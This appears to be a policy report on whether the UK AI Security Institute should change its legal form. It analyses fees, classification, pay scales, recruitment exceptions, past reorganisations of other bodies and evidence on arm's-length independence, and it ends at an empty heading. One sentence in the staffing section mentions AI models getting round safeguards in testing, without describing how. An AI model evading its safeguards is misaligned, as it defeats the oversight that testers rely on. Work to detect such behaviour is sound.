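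Even if ministers modelled AISI on ONR or the CAA, the ONS might not classify it as a public corporation. A company can't run a nuclear power station without ONR's licence or choose another nuclear regulator, and ONR sets its fees to recover its costs. The MHRA is in a very similar position, and the ONS classifies it as central government. The CAA's safety charges raise the same problem.

ONR also has less freedom than its classification suggests. Its board needs a minister's approval for the chief executive's appointment and pay. ONR follows *Managing Public Money*, and the head of the National Audit Office audits its accounts. It can still pay its specialists fairly well. Median pay in 2025–26 was £87,184, including bonuses and benefits. Its staff also belong to the civil service pension scheme.

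### How much AISI would have to charge

AISI has given its funding as £66 million a year. A simple calculation needs four assumptions:

- The whole £66 million counts as production costs, and charging for tests does not change it.
- All the fees count as sales.
- The companies pay equal amounts.
- The income lasts for at least three years.

AISI would then need more than £33 million a year in fees.

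| Companies paying | To pass the market test | To cover all costs |
|---|---|---|
| Five | More than £6.6 million each | £13.2 million each |
| Ten | More than £3.3 million each | £6.6 million each |

The first assumption probably makes the threshold too high. Suppose £6 million of the budget went on grants to outside researchers and £10 million on computers that last five years. The grants probably would not count as production costs, and only £2 million of the computers' price would count in the first year. If AISI had no older equipment, its costs would be £52 million and the threshold £26 million. Five companies would each have to pay more than £5.2 million, or ten companies more than £2.6 million.

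The largest developers could afford these sums but might not choose to pay them. They now give AISI access voluntarily, and a bill for several million pounds would be a good reason to stop. Private evaluators also test models, so AISI's prices might well be economically significant. Selling enough tests would be harder, because AISI's advice to the prime minister, its free software and much of its research add to its costs but have no obvious buyer. Other government departments could not easily make up the shortfall, because their purchases might not count unless AISI had won the work in competition.

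Ministers could try to solve this by moving only the paid tests into a separate company. Under HM Treasury's *Class (2013) 1* (2013), statisticians may treat two divisions of an agency as separate bodies if one sells services, the other does policy and regulatory work, and they keep separate accounts. A testing company might meet these conditions, but the people who tested models would then work for a different organisation from those who advised the prime minister.

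Parliament could make the income reliable by charging each of five developers a flat £7 million a year. That would raise £35 million, but the charge would almost certainly be a tax because the amount would not depend on the testing each company received. If Parliament instead charged developers for the hours each test took, the charge would look more like a fee. But if the law recognised only AISI's tests, developers would have no alternative supplier, so the fee would probably fail for the same reason as the MHRA's.

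Parliament might get round this by letting developers choose between AISI and approved private testers. AISI's prices would then affect demand, and its fees could count as sales. But developers could also choose the most lenient tester.

### Why AISI could not become a trading fund

Under the Government Trading Funds Act 1973, a trading fund, such as Dstl before 2017, financed itself from its receipts, outside the annual Estimates. More than half of its revenue had to come from the goods and services it provided, and both its minister and the Treasury had to believe that trading fund status would improve its management.

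The Cabinet Office closed the trading fund route to new agencies because it put them under two conflicting sets of rules. The Treasury treated a trading fund as a public corporation for budgets and accounts, while the Cabinet Office controlled it as part of a department with civil service staff. Existing funds could continue, subject to review, but new bodies that want to trade have to consider other commercial models.

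As an ordinary executive agency, AISI could still charge for some tests, like Dstl does now. It would probably have to become a company or a statutory corporation to fund itself from sales and sit outside the Cabinet Office's Estimate.

### Depending on the companies that pay

A tester that lives on fees from AI companies may be reluctant to upset them. Suppose AISI earned £35 million a year from five developers, or 53% of its costs. If one left after a bad result, AISI would lose £7 million and its sales would fall to 42% of costs. With ten developers paying £3.5 million each, losing one would still reduce sales to 48% of costs. The ONS would not reclassify AISI over one poor year, but AISI's managers would have to replace the lost income immediately. To keep a customer happy, they could choose easier tests or give the developer longer to fix a problem before AISI published it, all without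 falsifying anything.

The best reply is to make the charges compulsory and tie them to costs. A developer could not then stop paying because it disliked a result, and AISI would make no profit from attracting more business. ONR works roughly like this. In 2025–26 it placed the Hartlepool nuclear power station under "significantly enhanced" regulatory attention, even though nuclear operators pay for its work. This one case shows that a regulator can act against a company that pays it, though it does not prove that ONR is always tough.

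Compulsory charges would not remove all the pressure. With only five or ten payers, each could afford to dispute its bills. A developer could also threaten to launch its models elsewhere first. Parliament could reduce these risks by letting AISI set the charges under a published formula and by guaranteeing a grant for research that no developer wanted to fund.

Compulsory charges would make AISI less dependent on each developer, but they would probably fail the market test that a public corporation must meet. An NDPB or non-ministerial department with a legal power to charge would be a more realistic way to have the AI industry pay for independent testing.

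## What staffing and budget records show

The records so far show little sign that civil service rules keep out the engineers AISI needs. If they did, ministers would have a strong practical reason to move it outside the Crown. AISI has recruited more than 100 technical staff while inside a department, and it pays many of them more than the senior officials who run ordinary teams. But it needed special permission to hire some of them, and those appointments last only two years.

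### Headcount and budget

DSIT's annual report for 2025–26 covers AISI's last full financial year before its move to the Cabinet Office. In it, DSIT's permanent secretary, Emran Mian, wrote that AISI had grown to over 100 technical staff, but he did not give a total. In a job notice for a new director, AISI said it had about 200 people, including policy, operations and national security staff. An undated notice for a *Deputy Director, Talent & Operations*, published under the institute's old name, gave a figure of around 250. AISI may have shrunk, or the two figures may include different people, because some of those who work there are secondees or consultants. DSIT had 3,895 people on its payroll in March 2026, so AISI, at about 200 people, made up about 5% of the department.

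AISI's spending is harder to find. DSIT's annual report divides the £15.5 billion it spent in 2025–26 into 12 main areas, such as the Met Office and the Government Digital Service, and AISI is not one of them. The best published figures are plans. DSIT (2025) allocated AISI £66 million for 2025–26 and £60 million for each of the following four years, which was meant to maintain its current operations. The drop to £60 million is a 9% cut before inflation. If prices rose by 2% a year, £60 million in 2029–30 would buy as much as £56.5 million in 2026–27. DSIT described its allocations as a guide and kept the freedom to move money between programmes and years.

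A year later, shortly before the Budget of October 2026, ministers announced an additional £120 million for AISI in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), but did not say how many years it would cover. If AISI received it evenly over the three years from April 2027, its budget would rise by two-thirds, to £100 million a year. On the simple calculation used earlier, it would then need more than £50 million a year in fees to count as a public corporation.

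A directorate's budget can grow quickly when ministers want it to. But without separate accounts, an outsider would find it hard to check whether the extra money had reached AISI or had replaced money that the Cabinet Office moved elsewhere.

### The technical allowance

AISI pays its technical staff a base salary and a "technical allowance" on top. AISI's *Expression of Interest*, an undated notice for researchers and engineers, gives the full scale:

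| Level | Base salary | Technical allowance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £65,000–£75,000 |
| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £85,000–£95,000 |
| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £105,000–£115,000 |
| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £125,000–£135,000 |
| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 |

AISI tells applicants in *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI* that the allowance is ordinary pay, which staff can spend as they like. It makes up between 39% and 50% of total pay. Levels 6 and 7 have the same base salary and differ only in the allowance. The pay scale is separate from the civil service's framework for digital, data and technology specialists, on the grounds that AISI's jobs need deeper expertise in advanced AI.

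Most offers fall within this scale, but AISI can go higher. When it advertised for a *Research Director*, one of its most senior scientific jobs, AISI said it would consider paying more than £145,000, the top of its usual range.

The main drawback for staff is a smaller pension. AISI contributes 28.97% of the base salary and nothing on the allowance. In the current civil service scheme, each year of work adds 2.32% of that year's pensionable pay to a person's annual pension. A year at Level 7 would therefore add about £1,730, compared with about £3,360 if the whole £145,000 counted. AISI's *Cyber Security Researcher* notice offers the same total pay at Levels 4 to 6 but with lower base salaries, so new recruits under that notice would have built up smaller pensions.

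AISI's pension is generous by the standards of a body outside the Crown. At Level 7, the employer contributes about £21,600 a year. If AISI became an NDPB with a scheme like ARIA's, a basic 5% contribution on the full £145,000 would be £7,250.

### How the pay compares inside government

The median total pay in DSIT and its agencies was £61,431 in 2025–26, and three-quarters of staff received less than about £74,000. Even the lowest AISI technical salary is above that median, and every salary from Level 4 upwards is well above £74,000. The gap is slightly smaller than it looks, because DSIT's figures leave out a 2025 pay rise that it had not yet paid.

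Some AISI researchers have higher salaries than senior managers. AISI advertised its deputy director for talent and operations at £81,000 to £117,800. A Level 6 researcher earns more than the top of that range without having to manage a large team of officials. Ollie Ilott, a former director of AISI, ran DSIT's AI work as interim director general from August 2025 at an annual rate of £135,000 to £140,000, which was less than a Level 7 researcher's salary. But if his whole salary counted towards his pension, his total package was probably larger, at roughly £177,000 against £167,000.

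DSIT later advertised Ilott's job as a permanent post paying up to £174,000 (Dunton, 2026, *DSIT offers £174k for AI and emerging tech DG*). The department's highest-paid director was the government's chief scientific adviser, Angela McLean, at £205,000 to £210,000. Thirteen employees of the ministerial department or its agencies earned more than she did, one of them £312,000. DSIT did not say which teams they worked in, so it is unclear whether any were AISI researchers.

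AISI's budget does not seem to be what limits its salaries. Paying 100 technical staff the top rate of £145,000 each would cost £16.7 million with pension contributions but before National Insurance, about a quarter of the £66 million planned for 2025–26. The actual cost for 100 people would be lower, since most technical staff earn less. AISI also has to pay for other staff, computing and research grants, including the Alignment Project, which has awarded more than £27 million to over 60 teams. It could still find the money for a few much higher salaries, but it would need permission to pay them.

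Pay at AISI is difficult to compare fairly with pay at private laboratories because AI companies often pay researchers partly in shares, whose value depends on when the employee can sell them and at what price. A senior researcher who joined AISI from a leading company would probably take a large pay cut, but a published salary range would not show how large.

Besides pay, AISI offers applicants access to models before release, plenty of computing power, direct influence on government and freedom to do research without "product pressure". Some of these attractions depend on AISI being inside government, so some candidates might not prefer an NDPB that could pay £250,000 but had lost direct access to the prime minister.

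### An exception from open competition

The speed of hiring, as well as pay, made it hard for AISI to recruit. In 2024 it told the Civil Service Commission, which can allow exceptions to open competition, that the researchers it wanted were used to starting work about a week after applying. The Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) reports both this and DSIT's argument that it had to build the team urgently and could not find the necessary skills elsewhere in government.

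The Commission responded with a pilot of "class approvals". A department normally needs the Commission's approval before it makes an exceptional appointment at Pay Band 2, the usual band for directors, or above. Under a class approval, the process is different:

1. The Commission and the department agree conditions in advance, such as the type of job and the interviews that candidates must pass.
2. The department chooses people who meet the conditions and appoints them without asking about each one.
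3. The department regularly reports the appointments to the Commission, which publishes those at Pay Band 2 level and above.

The Commission first let AISI recruit a small number of people this way. After AISI improved its procedures and reporting, the Commission increased DSIT's allowance for exceptions but did not publish the new number. It has since used the same approach with other organisations.

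The exception lets AISI appoint a strong candidate without first running a full open competition, so an equally good researcher who did not know about the job might never get to apply. The conditions still included several technical and behavioural interviews. AISI's usual process for technical jobs also includes one or two skills assessments, such as a coding test, and a conversation with its leaders.

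The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists 33 appointments by this route that departments reported for April to September 2025, 15 of them at AISI. Those 15 included its head of testing, its head of alignment (research on making AI systems do what people intend), its chief information security officer and several software and research engineers. The other 18 were all secondments, mostly of lawyers and academics.

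The Commission's list includes people whose salary reaches Pay Band 2 even if their grade is lower, so an engineer on it is not necessarily a director. DSIT had 41 senior civil servants in that band in March 2026, but some of AISI's specialists may not be among them. The list leaves out appointments at lower pay, so AISI may have made many more exceptions than the 15 listed.

All 15 appointments were for 24 months, so the earliest will end by about spring 2027. To stay longer, appointees would presumably have to win their jobs in open competition or get the Commission to agree to another arrangement. Losing several at once could harm the Institute's testing, because a tester who knows how an earlier model got round a safeguard may be quicker to spot the same behaviour in a new one.

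The time limit is the best staffing argument for making AISI an NDPB outside the Crown. Such a body could give the same people permanent contracts from the start, without asking the Commission. An executive agency or a non-ministerial department could not, because its staff would still be civil servants. The CMA, a non-ministerial department, is on the same list, with 12 legal secondees approved for between five and eight months.

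AISI's move to the Cabinet Office may also have complicated its recruitment. The Commission gave the larger allowance to DSIT, which no longer exists, so the Cabinet Office would presumably need an equivalent allowance for AISI to keep recruiting in the same way. A statutory body that did its own hiring would not face this problem when a prime minister reorganised departments.

Nationality has been less of an obstacle than the general civil service rules suggest. AISI tells applicants for technical jobs that it can hire almost all nationalities and sponsor their visas, although its other staff must meet the normal civil service requirements. Becoming an NDPB would therefore do little to help it hire an American engineer. Security vetting could be a greater barrier, and changing AISI's legal form would not change the vetting requirements. The two more common levels of clearance usually require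 at least two years of recent residence in the UK, and the highest usually requires ten.

This evidence doesn't show that AISI hires everyone it wants. Nobody has published how many candidates turned it down because of pay, and that number can't be worked out from the people it did hire. Keeping staff may be harder than attracting them. AISI's careers page quotes its former chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its former research director, Yarin Gal, so at least two of its scientific leaders have left those jobs. But people leave for many reasons, and researchers also move often between companies, so two departures are weak evidence about civil service pay.

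### Pay controls across the forms

Two central controls limit pay in most of the forms AISI could take. The Cabinet Office publishes annual guidance on pay rises for staff below the senior civil service. The guidance covers ministerial and non-ministerial departments, executive agencies and, generally, NDPBs. For 2025–26 it allowed average rises of up to 3.25%, with another 0.5% for particular problems such as low pay. For senior civil servants, an independent review body makes pay recommendations to the Prime Minister.

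The other control requires the Chief Secretary to the Treasury to approve individual salaries above a threshold, both for civil servants and for other public appointments where ministers have a say over pay. The Treasury set the threshold at £150,000 in 2018, and it may have changed since. AISI's normal pay scale stops at £145,000, just below that. This could be a coincidence, but a manager who wanted to hire an engineer within a few weeks would have good reason to avoid a salary that needed this approval.

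Leaving the department would not automatically exempt AISI from these controls. The Chancellor granted ARIA its higher limits for 24 senior roles; they did not come from its legal form. The same number of exemptions would cover nearly a quarter of AISI's technical staff.

The Treasury could give AISI a similar exemption without moving it, though engineers elsewhere in government might then ask for the same. Those requests would be easier to refuse if AISI were a separate organisation, because its staff would no longer be colleagues in the same department. This advantage still depends on the Treasury being willing to grant the exemption.

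### AISI beside four other bodies

The table compares AISI with one body of every other form. It also includes DSIT, because its median pay gives a rough idea of ordinary pay in a department.

| Body | Form | Pay | Main source of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Directorate | Most technical offers £65,000–£145,000 (undated scale) | Its department's Estimate; £66 million planned for 2025–26 |
| DSIT | Ministerial department | Median £61,431 and highest £312,000 in 2025–26, including agencies | Its own Estimate; £15.5 billion spent in 2025–26 |
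| Dstl | Executive agency | Its own grades, within a total pay settlement that the ministry and the Treasury approve (2025 framework) | Charges to the departments that commission its research |
| CMA | Non-ministerial department | Central pay controls, unless the Treasury agrees an exception | Its own Estimate |
| ARIA | Executive NDPB | May exceed normal limits for 24 senior roles (2022 agreement) | Grant in aid; £184 million planned for 2025–26 |
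| ONR | Public corporation, by its own description | Median £87,184 in 2025–26 | Mostly industry charges; £99.5 million in 2025–26 |

AISI can offer an engineer £145,000, which shows that a directorate within a department can pay specialists well. It is plausible that a department could not match pay at a leading AI company, but it is not obvious that any of the other public bodies in the table could either.

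ONR's median pay is 42% higher than DSIT's, but ONR's legal form may have little to do with the difference. Much of ONR's work needs experienced nuclear specialists, whereas DSIT also employs many policy officials and administrators. AISI's Level 4 salaries range from slightly below ONR's median to above it, although ONR's figure includes bonuses and benefits. A median for AISI's technical staff alone, which DSIT has not published, might well be higher than ONR's.

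Size also complicates the comparison. Dstl employs thousands of people, so raising its engineers' pay to AISI's rates would cost far more and attract much more attention from the Treasury. AISI could be an exception partly because it was small. If Parliament gave it a duty to test every advanced model and it grew to 1,000 staff, the Treasury might be stricter about its allowances, whatever its legal form.

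DSIT also expected ARIA's budget to rise from £184 million in 2025–26 to £400 million in 2029–30, while AISI's planned budget fell and then stayed flat. Ministers chose a larger budget for ARIA because they wanted it to fund more research. ARIA's Act does not require them to pay it any particular sum, so the increase does not show that an Act of Parliament protects a body's funding. The extra £120 million for AISI in 2026 came from a similar choice by ministers.

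A better test of whether form affects pay would follow the same jobs before and after an organisation changed form. It would also need to record any special exemptions, because a new body that started with higher pay limits might have been able to get them under its old form.

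## What happened when bodies changed form

British ministers can usually move, merge or close a unit that belongs to a department without a vote in Parliament. They did this to AISI, the UK Space Agency and Public Health England. They needed regulations to move the Building Safety Regulator out of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), because an Act had put it there. But that change took about as long as closing the Space Agency, so needing legislation doesn't always slow ministers down.

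### AISI's move to the Cabinet Office

Burnham's government announced the break-up of DSIT on 21 July 2026, according to MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026), and published the details the next day. AISI was a directorate before the move and is still one.

The Prime Minister moved AISI by making a different department responsible for the same officials. This did not require an order or an Act, because AISI had no functions under any Act to transfer. Starmer used the same method in April 2026, when he told MPs in a written statement that the Integrated Security Fund, which pays for work on threats to Britain, had moved from the Foreign Office to the Cabinet Office (Starmer, 2026).

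Some reorganisations need an Order in Council, a type of secondary legislation that the King makes on ministers' advice. Under the Ministers of the Crown Act 1975, such an order can transfer statutory functions, property and contracts from one minister to another. Sunak created DSIT on 7 February 2023, and it had been working for twelve weeks when the order that completed the legal changes, *The Secretaries of State for Energy Security and Net Zero* (2023), came into force on 3 May.

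Ministers might want a similar order for AISI's contracts. The 2023 order made the Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology a "corporation sole", a legal person consisting of whoever holds the office, so that contracts in the office's name stay in force when the minister changes. When Lisa Nandy took office as culture secretary in July 2026, the Privy Council (2026) recorded her new title with the old science and technology title in brackets. She probably now holds the old legal office too. If DSIT signed AISI's agreements with developers in that office's name, and no order has transferred them, Nandy could be the minister formally responsible for them, although she otherwise has no role in AISI. The Crown would still have to honour the agreements, but a developer's lawyers might reasonably ask which minister they were dealing with.

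AISI kept the same day-to-day minister. Narayan was already responsible for it as a junior minister at DSIT, according to Akin's *First Cabinet-Level UK AI Minister* (2026). Penketh's *All change in government departments for the tech sector* explains that he now attends cabinet and works across the Cabinet Office and the business department.

Louise Haigh is the senior minister at the Cabinet Office. The Privy Council's list of business for 21 July includes her among the secretaries of state, as First Secretary of State. So if an Act gave "the Secretary of State" a power to demand access to AI models, she could probably use it through AISI without a transfer order.

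The move also brought AISI closer to the people who make AI policy. The Cabinet Office set up an AI Taskforce to run the government's AI strategy and find ways for AI to help the economy. When Jade Leung became AISI's vice-chair in September, she also became the taskforce's security adviser. This could help AISI's warnings reach policymakers quickly, but it does little to keep AISI's testing independent of the government's hopes for the industry.

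AISI's accounting officer used to be DSIT's permanent secretary, Emran Mian. The Cabinet Office now has that responsibility, but the budget takes longer to move than the officials. In a government template, *Accounting Officer Appointment Letter*, the department giving up a function agrees to transfer the funding through a Main or Supplementary Estimate. After a change in July, this would normally be the Supplementary Estimate early the next year. Ministers have not said how much money will move with AISI, and the Cabinet Office's latest accounts end in March 2026, before AISI joined it.

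Other parts of DSIT waited longer to learn where they would move. Two weeks after the announcement, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, complained that ministers had not confirmed a list of teams and destinations that had appeared in the media. Markson's *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup* (2026) quotes her as saying this worried "thousands of civil servants". In early September ministers told her committee that a few policy areas and corporate functions still had no settled destination. MLex's *UK govt details unfinished transfers after scrapping tech ministry* (2026) reports that the business department kept some AI policy, including growth and infrastructure.

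With DSIT gone, the official remit of Onwurah's parliamentary committee shrank to the Government Office for Science, according to Research Agenda's *Science committee to go back to its old remit* (2026). The Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee, which normally covers the Cabinet Office, specialises in the civil service and the constitution. As a side effect, the decision about departments therefore left AISI without an obvious committee to scrutinise it, although Onwurah's committee can still invite it to give evidence.

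### The UK Space Agency

The UK Space Agency was an executive agency of DSIT. In August 2025 ministers announced that they would absorb it into the department, and by 1 September a minister had written to the science committee about the merger (UK Parliament, *Correspondence from Minister of State for Data Protection and Telecoms*, 2025). The merger took effect on 1 April 2026, a little over seven months after the announcement.

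The agency had no founding Act, so ministers could end its status themselves. They did so after the Cabinet Office reviewed arm's-length bodies, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from Minister for Digital Economy* (2026), which summarises a letter from the minister responsible, Baroness Lloyd. The agency joined DSIT's existing space policy team in a new directorate, which kept the agency's name as a brand. Officials expected to finish joining up the computer systems by June.

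The agency's staff were already DSIT civil servants, and its contracts already belonged to the department, so neither needed a legal transfer. Staff got a new management structure, with a director in charge instead of a chief executive.

Lloyd argued that the merger would cut duplication and bring space policy "closer to ministers". She also wrote in her letter that each £1 of public investment in European Space Agency programmes had brought Britain £7.49 in direct benefits. That figure supports spending on space, but it does not show that a directorate spends the money better than an agency did. Burnham abolished DSIT less than four months after the merger, which left little time to find out whether it does.

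### Public Health England

Public Health England was an executive agency of the health department. Its scientists tracked infectious diseases, and other staff worked on problems such as smoking and obesity. On 18 August 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic, the health secretary, Matt Hancock, announced that he would replace it. The government created the UK Health Security Agency, also an executive agency, in April 2021. The new agency took over the work on infectious diseases that October, more than thirteen months after the announcement.

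Hancock did not need an Act to close Public Health England, because it had used the health secretary's own legal powers, which stayed with the health secretary after it closed. Regulations removed its name from other legislation, but only to keep that legislation up to date.

The change was harder for staff than might be expected of one made without an Act, because ministers split the organisation. Most of the work on smoking and obesity went to a new office inside the health department. Staff who moved there or to the new agency stayed in the same civil service department. The team that kept the national cancer registry had to change employer because it went to NHS Digital, a separate corporation.

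Ministers wanted to combine Public Health England's scientists with the much larger Test and Trace programme. Critics thought that Hancock was blaming the agency for the government's own mistakes, and that a pandemic was a bad time to reorganise it. Both accounts could be true, and the agency's legal form let him reorganise it whatever his motive.

The head of the National Audit Office could not give an opinion on the new agency's first accounts, for 2021–22, because he lacked enough evidence and the agency's financial controls were weak. The reorganisation was not the only cause of these problems, since taking over Test and Trace, with its huge contracts and stocks, would have been difficult for any organisation. AISI is far smaller and simpler, but it would also need working financial controls from the first day if it began to produce its own accounts.

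Public Health England's predecessor, the Health Protection Agency, was an NDPB with its own Act from 2004, so ministers needed Parliament to pass the Health and Social Care Act 2012 before they could abolish it and move its work into the health department. Eight years later, they could close Public Health England without an Act, by announcing the closure in a speech and carrying it out administratively.

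### The Building Safety Regulator

Parliament set up the Building Safety Regulator after the Grenfell Tower fire, which killed 72 people in London in 2017. The Building Safety Act 2022 made the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), a non-departmental public body with Crown status, the regulator. Builders soon complained that the regulator took too long to approve high-rise projects, and in June 2025 ministers announced they would move it to a new body under the housing department.

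The 2022 Act named HSE as the regulator, so ministers could not move the job simply by announcing it, but the Levelling-up and Regeneration Act 2023 had already given them the power to replace HSE through regulations. They published a draft on 11 November 2025 under the "draft affirmative" procedure, in which both Houses of Parliament must approve regulations before ministers can make them (UK Parliament's *Building Safety Regulator (Establishment of New Body and Transfer of Functions etc.)* (2026)). The final version appeared on 12 January 2026, according to TSO's *Daily List no. 008* (2026), the official publisher's record of new legislation. The new body took over on 27 January, eleven weeks after the draft and about seven months after the announcement.

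HSE is a legal person, so its contracts for building safety did not automatically transfer to the new body. Staff also had to change organisations, unlike those at the Space Agency. Despite both problems, the change was fairly quick.

A bill for AISI could include a clause like the one in the 2023 Act. If Parliament gave testing powers to an existing regulator and let ministers replace that regulator by regulations, a later government could create a separate AISI without having to find time for another bill. The clause would also let a government take the work away from a regulator it disliked, though only with the approval of both Houses.

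### Announcement, regulations or Act

| Body | Before | After | How ministers did it | Time from announcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Directorate of DSIT | Directorate of the Cabinet Office | Announcement | Immediate for responsibility; longer for the budget |
| UK Space Agency | Executive agency | Directorate of DSIT | Announcement | About seven months |
| Public Health England | Executive agency | Executive agency, with some work moved elsewhere | Announcement, then minor regulations | More than thirteen months |
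| Building Safety Regulator | Part of HSE, a Crown NDPB | Separate arm's-length body | Regulations under an existing Act | About seven months |

How ministers can change a body's form depends on whether an Act gives its work to a particular organisation or minister. If an Act names the organisation, ministers need a new Act or a power that Parliament has already given them. If an Act gives the power to a particular minister, an Order in Council can usually transfer it. If no Act mentions the work, an announcement is enough.

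The Investment Security Unit, which examines company takeovers, shows how this could affect AISI if its minister gained testing powers. When the unit moved to the Cabinet Office, the 2023 order that dealt with DSIT also transferred functions under the National Security and Investment Act. In July 2026 Burnham sent the unit back to the business department. The statutory powers meant more paperwork for ministers but did not stop them from moving the unit.

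Ministers have occasionally had wider powers to reorganise statutory bodies. They reformed HSE in 2008 through an order under the Legislative and Regulatory Reform Act 2006, after consultation and parliamentary scrutiny. The Public Bodies Act 2011 let them abolish or merge many named bodies by order, but its lists expired after five years. The protection a statute gave AISI would therefore depend on the statute's wording and on any later Act. ARIA's statute, for example, prevents ministers from dissolving it by regulations until 2032.

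Four cases can show what the law allows, but not what usually happens. Ministers got the change they wanted in all four. A fairer sample would include plans they abandoned or Parliament blocked. None of the bodies became a non-ministerial department or a public corporation. It is too early to tell whether AISI, space policy or building safety will work better under its new arrangements.

### What reorganisation costs

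The full cost of moving a public body is hard to measure because most of it is staff time, which appears in ordinary budgets. The Institute for Government's *Making and breaking Whitehall departments* (2010) estimated that extra staff and buildings for a completely new department cost £15 million or more in the first year. That figure excludes pay rises and lost productivity.

When teams from different departments join, pay rises can cost much more than buildings. People who do the same job may have different salaries, and it is easier to raise the lower salary than to cut the higher one. Dunlop writes in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination* that new computer systems, pay alignment and lost productivity can bring the total cost to hundreds of millions of pounds.

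These estimates are a poor guide to the cost of changing AISI's form. The £15 million would be a quarter of the £60 million a year that DSIT originally planned for AISI, but the £15 million covers a department with its own team of ministers, and prices have risen a lot since 2010. AISI has about 200 people, so even an expensive move should cost far less than breaking up DSIT. An NDPB's extra running costs would recur every year, whereas a transfer between departments mostly costs money once.

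Lost time might matter more to AISI than money. Starmer's government moved the Government Digital Service from the Cabinet Office to DSIT in July 2024, and MPs blamed the move for operational delays, according to Civil Service World's *Abolishing DSIT risks 'overloading' other departments, committee chair warns*. Dunlop mentions problems with recruiting senior staff. Burnham moved the service again in 2026. A delay of a few months could be more serious for AISI than for a government website, because an AI developer could launch a new model in that time.

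### Two readings of easy change

A body that works on AI benefits from being easy to reorganise. In 2023 ministers turned a taskforce into an institute within months, and in 2026 they moved it to the department that serves the Prime Minister. If a model suddenly became dangerous in an unforeseen way, they could merge AISI with another team the same week. A statutory body might have to wait for Parliament to change its functions.

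But because AISI is easy to move, it also depends on what each prime minister cares about. In October 2025 Starmer's government moved digital identity policy from DSIT to the Cabinet Office with immediate effect. The technology secretary, Liz Kendall, explained that digital identity was a top priority for the Prime Minister, according to Biometric Update's *UK shifts digital ID policy, oversight lead from DSIT to Cabinet Office*. Nine months later a new prime minister moved the policy to the culture department. AISI currently has Burnham's attention, but his successor could move it just as quickly to a department with little interest in AI risk.

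Dunlop thinks breaking up DSIT was a mistake because it separated AI policy from digital government and left the AI minister working across two departments. Onwurah saw some merit in spreading technology policy across government but feared important issues would be given lower priority. Their disagreement is mainly about policy, and AISI's testing may suffer less than other work because the whole institute moved together.

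If Parliament had to vote on changes to AISI, ministers would have to publish their plan and defend it before it took effect. By contrast, two weeks after Burnham had abolished DSIT, Onwurah was still asking where its teams were going. A vote might not save AISI from a determined government, because MPs rarely reject regulations and normally cannot amend them. Parliament could also let ministers move AISI between departments freely but require both Houses to approve its closure or a merger.

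## What inquiries and statistical studies found about independence

An Act could make AISI harder to move or close, but it might not stop ministers from influencing its work. British inquiries have found that a public body's official category is a poor guide to how independent it is in practice. Statistical studies of European regulators suggest that legal protections increase independence, but only modestly. None of this research directly compares one British category with another, so ministers can't use it to work out how much independence AISI would gain by becoming, for example, an NDPB.

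### Inquiries into arm's-length bodies

*Arm's-length government confused, opaque and unaccountable, says PASC* (2014), the Public Administration Select Committee's summary of the report *Who's accountable?*, presents MPs' conclusion that the system was still "confused and opaque" despite recent reforms. The MPs used NHS England, which had a budget of £95.6 billion, as a case study. According to Public Sector Executive, the health department took two years during a major reorganisation to update the document explaining who was accountable for what.

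Bernard Jenkin, chair of the Public Administration Select Committee, thought the key to accountability was the quality of the relationship between a department and its arm's-length bodies, according to Civil Service World's *PASC says arm's-length government lacks transparency and accountability*. The academic Katherine Tonkiss told the committee that departments' capacity to oversee their bodies was a particular problem. If they were right, the skill of the officials who sponsored an independent AISI could matter as much as its legal form.

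The committee also wanted clearer categories, but ministers were reluctant. In a UK Parliament transcript, Jenkin asks the minister Nick Hurd why the government had shown so little interest in clarifying the categories after an earlier report. The government published its formal response to *Who's accountable?* in March 2015.

The Cabinet Office was already reviewing its classification, and the Institute for Government urged it to adopt a simpler scheme that the committee had endorsed. But the 2016 guidance kept the same three categories. The number of arm's-length bodies on the Cabinet Office's list fell from 463 in 2016 to 295 in 2019. The National Audit Office's *Central oversight of arm's-length bodies* (2021) attributes much of this fall to reclassification rather than a real reduction in the number of bodies. A body could therefore lose its label without becoming more or less independent.

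For the same report, the auditors examined 24 business cases for new bodies that departments had submitted between 2016 and 2020. They found that similar bodies could have different classifications, and that departments had sometimes decided to create a body before fully considering the business case. The details suggest that the approval process didn't do much to match form to function:

- 22 of the 24 addressed the Cabinet Office's three tests.
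- Nine did not consider a long list of alternatives.
- Six did not assess the new body's costs and benefits.
- None included everything the Cabinet Office required.

If nearly every proposal can pass the three tests, the fact that AISI can pass them is weak evidence that it should become a separate body. The business case for the Office for Environmental Protection was more persuasive because officials compared 18 options, 11 of which did not involve a public body.

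The auditors also looked at how departments managed bodies after creating them, and found that departments had updated only six of ten framework documents within the required three years. The National Audit Office's *Departments' oversight of arm's-length bodies* (2016) had already compared four departments, and MPs who followed up that work concluded that the government did not always understand how its bodies were performing.

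The Cabinet Office promised improvements, and its permanent secretary, Alex Chisholm, told MPs that departments would need bigger and better teams to oversee their bodies (Dunton, 2021, *Cabinet Office pledges new era of accountability for arm's-length bodies*). The Public Accounts Committee was still critical that September, and quoted the Cabinet Office's own description of the system as "an accident of history" (Global Government Forum, *UK government urged to strengthen control of arm's-length bodies*). MPs also accused the Cabinet Office of failing to enforce the code for public appointments (Local Government Lawyer, *MPs criticise Cabinet Office for failing to enforce code for public appointments*). The government replied formally in December 2021 but has kept the three tests.

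The Public Accounts Committee returned to the subject in April 2026, looking at small bodies. Its chair, Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, said successive governments had created them seemingly without considering whether they were always the most suitable option. He added that merging some could save money (Civil Service World's *Government should merge more small public bodies, report urges*). The Cabinet Office replied that it was already reviewing all arm's-length bodies to reduce duplication. A separate AISI would be small enough to be an obvious candidate for a merger.

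### Ministers' control in practice

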